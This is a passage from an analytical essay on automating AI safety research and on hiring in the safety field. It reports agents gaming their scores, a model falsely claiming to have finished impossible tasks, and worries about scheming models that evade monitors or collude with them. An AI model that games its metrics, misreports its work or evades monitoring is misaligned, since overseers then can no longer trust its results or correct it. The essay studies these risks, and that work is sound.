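Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. In April, human hints had made a large difference. The agents in August used a newer model and began with a literature survey, and either change might explain why they no longer needed the hints. They still depended on human ideas, because people had written most of what they read. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods were versions of one published technique.

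In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65 percent of the gap on a simulated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent was optimizing for that audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did, and the audit covered no other faults.

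In both experiments, some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers excluded the attempts they found.

### An objective score decided success

Both experiments worked much like a drug screen. In August, people chose the faults and the benchmarks, and agents tested 1,601 training methods. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model answers themselves, much as a screening team checks an assay before starting the automated screen. The disappointing result with Sonnet 4 also has a parallel in drug discovery, where a compound that binds to the protein on a plate often does nothing useful in a patient.

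Screening robots test compounds that people bought, whereas the agents devised the methods themselves, ran the experiments, and used each result to decide what to try next. People still chose the problems, and they had settled most of the evaluation in advance by writing the scoring rules.

Quick automated scoring made this possible. An agent that can try 150 methods doesn't have to be good at guessing which one will work, and Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste if it has enough variety. Their point applies when each attempt takes half an hour and a program can grade it. Anthropic acknowledges this limit, describing the April problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

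Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. This shift would give people new work, as the optimists would predict. But Chen and colleagues already want to automate part of that work with a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test. Someone still has to discover the fault, and agents have nothing to optimize if it is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

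### Misleading assurance without sabotage

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that even agents with no hidden aims could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe. They set aside the common worry that agents might sabotage the safety research they automate.

Under one plan for automating AI safety research, agents and people together study the next generation of agents and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new model is to be scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the developers deploy the new model, which then helps assess its successor. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

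The assessment depends on fuzzy tasks. Researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in test conversations, and judge how well these predict the behavior they care about. They also have to combine many findings into one estimate and decide which lines of research deserve more effort. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, and leave aside those that people do well without being able to state the rule, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus.

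Combining findings is hard because they may share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, and that all rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is initially thought equally likely to be scheming or not, and that each paper reports a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten tests. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then about 9 percent. A thousand more papers based on the theory would leave it at about 9 percent, so making such papers easier to produce does not help. Reducing the chance further requires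 someone to question the theory.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in agents' research to be harder to find than errors in people's. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents can also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and they produce so much work that reviewers are under pressure to hurry. Eventually their arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

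These are reasons to expect a problem, but there is still little evidence that it exists. Bowkis and colleagues cite a company test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29 percent of samples. But they also say that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, and they don't report how often reviewers miss errors in agents' research compared with people's. They have a stronger case that human approval is a poor guide to correctness on these tasks, whether a person or an agent did the work.

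In this account, the division of labor changes over time. At first, people set the targets, judge what the agents' results mean and assemble the safety assessment. Later, agents propose new measures and lines of research and assemble more of the assessment themselves. People still review the results, as a funding body does with its grants, but they give up much of the judgment their role used to involve. A flaw in a measure that agents invented would then spread to all the research that relied on it.

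Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to make agents reliable at fuzzy tasks. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check, and hope that the skill carries over. Anthropic has a version of this in mind for the April work, since a good method of weak-to-strong supervision might help train agents to judge work that has no clear test. But developers can't tell whether the skill has carried over without an independent way to judge the harder task. Developers could instead break a hard question into parts that people can judge, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Some parts may still be fuzzy, though, and existing schemes have no good way to combine answers that share the same uncertainty.

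### Empirical and conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, is more hopeful. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) deals with the same problem as the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which appeared a year later. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Examples in AI safety |
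|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | They see whether the number went up | Lowering a model's rate of sycophancy, improving weak-to-strong supervision |
| Empirical research | They run experiments and test predictions | Studying a model's inner workings, testing ways to detect scheming |
| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Describing threats that nobody can test yet, writing the overall case that a model is safe |

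Both of Anthropic's experiments belong in the first row, and Carlsmith's examples for that row include weak-to-strong supervision. He thinks people have a good record of judging empirical science, where experts often come to agree. Their record is much weaker in conceptual fields such as philosophy and political debate, where disagreements last for centuries. Conceptual research can become empirical when someone finds a way to test it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual in this sense, because people could check its predictions.

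Carlsmith is hopeful partly because agents need only match the best human researchers to be a great help, and people can judge work at that level much more easily than work far beyond it. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems, because they want AI to do biology, product design and their own AI development, which all include fuzzy tasks.

He mainly argues that automating empirical research would help people check conceptual research. A very large number of capable agents could test debate and other methods of supervision, look for signs of deception inside models, and study when good behavior in one setting carries over to another. People could then rely less on reading each argument and more on knowing how trustworthy its source is. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook, for example, can still ask who wrote and reviewed it. At present,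 people know less about an agent's aims than about a colleague's.

Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to fit many findings together. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this themselves to build agents as good as the best human researchers. The two positions differ mainly on whether methods that work on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them.

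Bowkis and colleagues suggest a relevant experiment. Non-experts, with help from agents, would judge questions that experts can already answer, and the researchers would check whether the help led them to the right verdicts. Success would support Carlsmith, but it would cover only questions that somebody can answer. Until such results exist, the evidence supports handing agents much of the work in the table's first row, some in the second, and very little in the third without close human review.

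### How safety research differs from the fields in the precedents

A safety researcher who uses an agent relies on the same kind of system she is investigating, and it may have the fault she is looking for. By contrast, FORTRAN's users weren't studying whether compilers were trustworthy, and although a DNA sequencer could misread a gene, its errors were unrelated to the disease that biologists were studying. In the August experiment, Claude models proposed the methods, read the code for rule-breaking, conducted the simulated conversations and graded them. If Claude models overlook some subtle form of flattery, each of these steps could miss it. The public benchmarks were a partial safeguard because other researchers had built them.

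Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) reports that none of the alignment researchers its reporter asked knew of a standard test for whether a model is ready to do safety research. The lack of such a test is a further reason to keep some human checkers, whose mistakes differ from the agents'. There was no equivalent reason to keep people in the earlier precedents. For example, once machines could read DNA better than people, nobody needed a human to do it.

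Mistakes in the precedents were also easier to correct. When FORTRAN's first users found faults in the compiler, IBM sent them corrections on punched cards. Drug-screening teams retested their hits, and clinical trials later ruled out many compounds that had looked promising in screening. Science in general corrects itself slowly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, until later experiments and theory disproved its existence. In AI safety, by contrast, an over-optimistic assessment may lead a company to deploy a misaligned model, and the harm may be irreversible by the time anyone notices.

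This difference applies mainly to future systems. Users notice when today's chatbots flatter them, and companies can retrain the models. Bowkis and colleagues say misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since they tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning. Gradual deployment, which works for new drugs, would also reveal many faults while they are still small. But it would not reveal a model that behaves well only until it has the power to misbehave. Neither people nor agents can learn good judgment from their mistakes in such cases, so the shortage of feedback that makes agents hard to train also limits how much anyone should trust human experts.

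Demand for safety research also works differently from demand for cotton. Employment in cotton grew because cheaper cloth found more buyers, but safety research isn't sold that way. Charities and governments fund it through grants, and AI companies fund it from their own budgets. Transformer estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, and that the number had grown sixfold by 2025, or about 29 percent a year. Agents could do little research during that period, so cheaper research can't explain most of the growth. Growing concern about AI, and the money that followed, is a more likely cause.

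The price of research still matters to some of these funders. A foundation with a fixed budget would pay for fewer people if machines did the execution, as in the earlier example. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy customers. One researcher told Transformer that a business buying an AI system needs it to tell employees the truth, especially when they don't want to hear it. No customer is asking for a fix to a rare fault that might appear in a much more capable model, so that work depends on how worried funders and company leaders are. Reassuring results from agents could make them less worried, and if those results were wrong, funders might cut the research that could have found the mistake.

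Finally, safety research may have a deadline. A delay in sequencing the human genome would only have postponed its benefits, but safety research loses much of its value if it arrives after the systems it was meant to make safe. Carlsmith therefore wants society to try hard to automate alignment research and also to slow the development of more capable AI, because even good agents need time to do the work.

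Workers in the precedents had years or decades to move to new tasks, so the usual reassurance that they will do so is weaker under a deadline. A deadline also makes unreliable agents more tempting. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options" than automating the research. But the August experiment may be a poor guide to how much agents can speed up safety research, because its training runs took half an hour each. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only when models work on a task for days, and an agent testing a fix for one of those would have to wait days for each result.

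## Whom the AI safety field should hire and train

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who work on AI safety. The most detailed recent attempt, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), lists organisations and estimates each one's full-time AI safety staff. Its totals are about 600 people in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, compared with about 300 and 100 in an earlier estimate for 2022. Over the longer run, technical staff grew by about 21 percent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 percent.

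The staff numbers come largely from organisations' websites, and the list has errors. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. The list also misses academics who study AI safety but don't belong to an organisation that uses the label.

How a count defines safety roles matters more than these errors. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, compared with only 25 in the count of the whole field. Olson's tally doesn't define a safety role, so it may include staff who remove harmful content from today's products.

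The number of people in training is less uncertain, and large for such a small field. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what organisations have published about hiring, Zurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. These are short programs in which newcomers usually work on a project with a mentor. If the field grew at its long-run rates, it would add about 280 posts a year, or one for every seven to nine fellows. The real odds are somewhat better, because some people attend several fellowships and posts also open when staff leave.

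The MATS fellowship reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If 80 percent of all this year's fellows did the same, 1,600 to 2,000 people would enter a field that had about 1,100 in 2025. That rate will almost certainly fall unless funding grows enormously.

### The people employers can't find

Employers still say they can't fill their posts. MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Even organisations with money had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hired only people who could work without much supervision. They gave more weight to a recommendation from a colleague they knew than to a degree or a publication. They considered research taste the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

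Other surveys agree. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a shortage of people who can lead work independently. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reports that Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, sees a shortage of research managers, who keep other people's projects on course. This agreement should carry less weight because, as Zurek warns, much of the published evidence comes from Kidd and MATS. A training organisation also has some interest in finding that the field needs more training.

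MATS asked similar questions in 2024, and yams, Jones and colleagues reported that most kinds of organisation wanted "iterators" above all, meaning people who run experiments quickly within an established line of research. In late 2025 employers still preferred iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who open up new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

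The shortages outside technical research are different. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several respondents said that one to three years of relevant experience and a short course could be enough for a job outside technical research. Since language models already translate well, employers presumably want Mandarin speakers for their contacts and knowledge of China.

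Zurek adds grantmakers, of whom there are only 30 to 60 worldwide, and information security specialists. Nearly half of the AI company posts on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for security skills. Governance employers want people who know how a government makes decisions and whom to talk to. Newcomers mostly learn this by working in government. Agents may soon write memos, but they have much less material about these relationships to learn from, so governance training may stay useful longer than training in running experiments.

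### Funding taste instead of execution

Africa gives a fairly detailed argument for the advice, mentioned at the start, to stop funding implementation. Africa expects AI to automate a task quickly if people can easily check the output, specify the task clearly and get fast feedback, and if the task has plenty of training data and draws on few fields. Because these properties tend to occur together, Africa sorts alignment work into four categories.

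| Category | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 | Africa's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months | Build tools for it and stop hiring or funding mainly for it |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Fast progress in machine learning, slower in theory | Fund it |
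| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | AI perhaps doubles people's output, with no larger change within 18 months | Fund it and do it in-house |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding which research directions deserve effort | Probably the last to go | Do it in-house |

The first category is execution. The second mixes execution with choosing the next step, and the other two are mostly choosing problems and evaluating results.

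Africa gives this advice mainly because three of the team's five research agendas hadn't found a precise question to work on, and more programmers wouldn't help with that. As execution gets easier, someone who can find such a question becomes more valuable, as in the weak-link models. Other teams may be in a different position. Employers in the MATS interviews still wanted iterators, which suggests that some were.

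The forecast for formalization and strategy has weak support. Africa describes the quantitative evidence on formalization as "Thin!" and bases the forecast for strategic judgment mostly on the fact that nobody has claimed to automate it. Africa also considers that taste may be only a form of search that looks like intuition to people, in which case machines might acquire it suddenly. A new way to check alignment claims could have a similar effect by turning some formalization into ordinary technical work.

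One of the results Africa cited on open-ended work is now out of date. It came from FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 37.5 percent. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version. This weakens the suggestion that mathematicians will be essential for longer than experimental researchers. But these problems have checkable answers, so by Africa's own criteria, solving them is closer to carrying out a specified task than to choosing what to prove.

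The timing also seems to contain a mistake. Africa starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the longest task a model completes in half of its attempts. The best models stood at about 14.5 hours. If that doubles every 129 days, it reaches about 103 hours after a year. Africa gives this as four to five days, which is right only for 24-hour days. A skilled person working eight hours a day would need about thirteen working days.

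Africa concludes that by mid-2027 agents will manage projects of about a week but not a full research cycle, so the note's assumptions imply faster progress than its conclusion. But Africa suspects that the 14.5-hour figure was too high. METR also cautioned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it would be hard to tell whether the forecast is on track.

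### Automating safety work now

Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, writing in a personal capacity in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, thinks a period of between three months and three years could largely decide whether AI turns out well or badly. He therefore argues that safety researchers should be able to use each new model as soon as it arrives. Some preparation will take months or years however capable the models are, such as improving physical security, changing a company's habits, or persuading its managers to set aside computing power for safety.

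One of his examples is a system in which a trusted AI model monitors other models for bad behavior. Before a new model comes out, a team prepares tests of whether it deliberately underperforms and whether it would collude with the models it would monitor. If the new model passes the tests when it arrives, it takes over the monitoring, and if it fails, an older trusted model monitors it while it does other safety work.

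Hobbhahn expects agents first to build complicated environments for testing models, following people's specifications, and later to improve those environments around the clock. People would keep deciding which threats to test for until a later stage. He expects agents to help with monitoring early, because much of the progress there comes from many small changes that need no great insight.

In the meantime, he wants researchers to prepare work for agents by writing up projects clearly enough to hand over and by developing measures that can identify real progress among thousands of proposals, even when an agent is trying to game those measures. He suggests that in some areas researchers should spend a meaningful part of their time writing proposals instead of carrying them out. This approach suits research that splits into many independent projects better than research in which each step depends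 on the last.

Hobbhahn expects later AI systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but thinks a head start of a few months or years makes it worthwhile. This plan needs capable engineers immediately and may not need them for long, which favours hiring already skilled people over training beginners. Africa also makes an exception for people who build tools or are unusually good at directing agents, so the two disagree less about hiring than their headlines suggest.

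*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) is less hopeful, because automation may speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Alignment researchers have to settle conceptual questions, such as how a system should behave when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions. This gap is a good reason for the field to keep people who can work on such questions, but a poor reason for safety researchers to avoid agents, since companies will probably automate capabilities research whatever safety researchers do.

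Lermen also estimates that ten thousand agents, each writing a thousand tokens (word fragments) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would get through roughly 100 million words a day, about one ten-thousandth of that. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's computing power doubles every seven months. If the agents' output grew as fast, doubling the number of readers would offset only seven months of growth. A smaller number of people who can design samples and test AI monitors would therefore be more useful than more people to read the agents' work.

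In a separate post, *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen applies this to choosing trainees. He suspects that someone with a deep understanding of AI safety and no technical skill is now more valuable than someone with technical skill and no such understanding, since AI can do much of the implementation. He presents this as an intuition, and the cases in the *Sci∏vot* benchmark give reason to doubt it. In one, the agent's mistake came from a scoring program that had skipped a step. A person who couldn't read the code might have accepted the project's false note about it, as Claude Opus 5 did.

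### How long the field will need people

Some writers would rather expand the field quickly while human work still matters. Zurek thinks the field may have to grow very fast to solve alignment in time, and points out that this requires founding organisations or enlarging existing ones. Both need leaders and experienced managers, whom the fellowships mostly don't train, so a rapid increase in researchers alone would be limited by the shortage of supervisors.

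The opposite question is when to leave. Taylor (2024), in *When do alignment researchers retire?*, asked at what point people would stop being useful to alignment research. Taylor listed four things they might still do:

- provide data about human values
- try to expose misbehavior in AI systems
- set the research agenda
- make up for technical weaknesses in the AI's work

Seth Herd replied that people would probably do the last three for a few years after AI reached roughly human level. He thought human work would be "at its most intense and most important" then, because researchers would finally know what kind of mind they were aligning. If he is right, people who leave as soon as agents overtake them at some research tasks will leave too early. But this is one person's guess in a forum discussion. Ryan Greenblatt added that deciding what should happen with the future could occupy people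 for tens or hundreds of years, though the field doesn't hire for that job now.

People also leave for reasons that have little to do with automation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will keep AI under control, so there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. If he is wrong, departures like his will hurt the field by removing the experienced people employers have the most trouble finding.

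### The cost of training time

If someone trains for L years and AI can do the job as well as a person after T years, the training yields T − L working years, or none if T is smaller than L. Two years of training yields three working years if AI matches people at the job after five years, and none if it does so after one.

Nobody knows how long AI will take to acquire judgment (T). Suppose it is equally likely to take three years or ten. Someone who trains for two years would then have one year to work before AI acquires judgment in the first case and eight in the second, or 4.5 on average. The table also includes a three-month fellowship and a five-year doctorate.

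| Length of training | Working years if AI takes over after 1 year | Working years if AI takes over after 5 years | Expected working years at even odds of 3 or 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 4.75 | 6.25 |
| 2 years | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 5 years | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Of the 4.5 years, 4 come from the case in which humans continue to supply the judgment for ten years. Training people in judgment is therefore useful mainly if progress is slow. A funder might reasonably value a working year more highly in the fast case, when the field is close to its deadline. Even if that year counted five times as much, the fast case would contribute 2.5, compared with 4 from the slow case.

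The doctorate looks worst, partly because the calculation ignores the research that students do while they train. The three-month fellowship looks best, but few people acquire judgment in three months. Employers told MATS Research that a three-month project was often too short even to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. The first row is realistic mainly for people who bring judgment from another field, and they may find the move difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

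A two-year training program that starts in autumn 2026 will end a year after the period Africa's forecast covers. The forecast is therefore a good argument for giving more money and more agents to people who already have research taste, but not for training new people to develop it. That would require a bet on a longer period, which Africa doesn't make.

### How people learn judgment

The calculation assumes that a program can teach judgment directly. Many researchers learned it by executing research tasks, as new employees at Anthropic do. If agents do that work, employers have less reason to hire beginners, and ten years later there may be too few people who can judge the agents' results. Each employer has little reason to prevent this, since it can save money by hiring experienced people whom others trained.

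Some of the evidence supports this worry. Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers use AI tools much better than juniors, because they notice badly designed code and correct it. Juniors often accept the code, and someone has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI has already fallen behind. But the comparison of juniors and seniors rests only on managers' impressions. It shows that inexperienced people use AI badly today, not that using AI stops them from learning.

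*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tests that more directly. In the experiment, some of nearly a thousand high-school students practiced mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot. Their practice scores rose by 48 percent, but after the researchers took the chatbot away, these students did 17 percent worse than those who had never had it. Another group used a version designed to guide students without giving them the answer, which largely avoided the harm. School mathematics is very different from research taste, but the result suggests that it matters a great deal whether the learner or the machine does the thinking.

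The precedents are mildly reassuring about training beginners. General Motors engineers who learned FORTRAN could write useful programs without first mastering machine code, and biologists now interpret DNA sequences without having read a gel. FORTRAN and automated sequencing removed mechanical steps and left beginners plenty of decisions to practise on. But an agent that also chooses the next step removes some of that practice.

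Having agents run experiments could even help people learn faster. A student who used to run one experiment a week and can now run twenty finds out much sooner which of her guesses were wrong. This works only if she guesses first, so a training program could ask trainees to write down their choice and the result they expect before an agent runs anything. It could also have them check some of the agent's work by hand. People who want to manage research may need less of this practice, since Zurek notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

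Such programs still take time from senior researchers, who are scarce. Suppose each trainee takes a tenth of a senior researcher's time for two years, or 0.2 years in total. If a successful trainee provides the 4.5 expected working years from the table, and each of those years is worth as much as a senior researcher's, the program makes up for that time if about one trainee in 22 succeeds. If AI acquires judgment after three years, a successful trainee provides only one working year, and one in five has to succeed.
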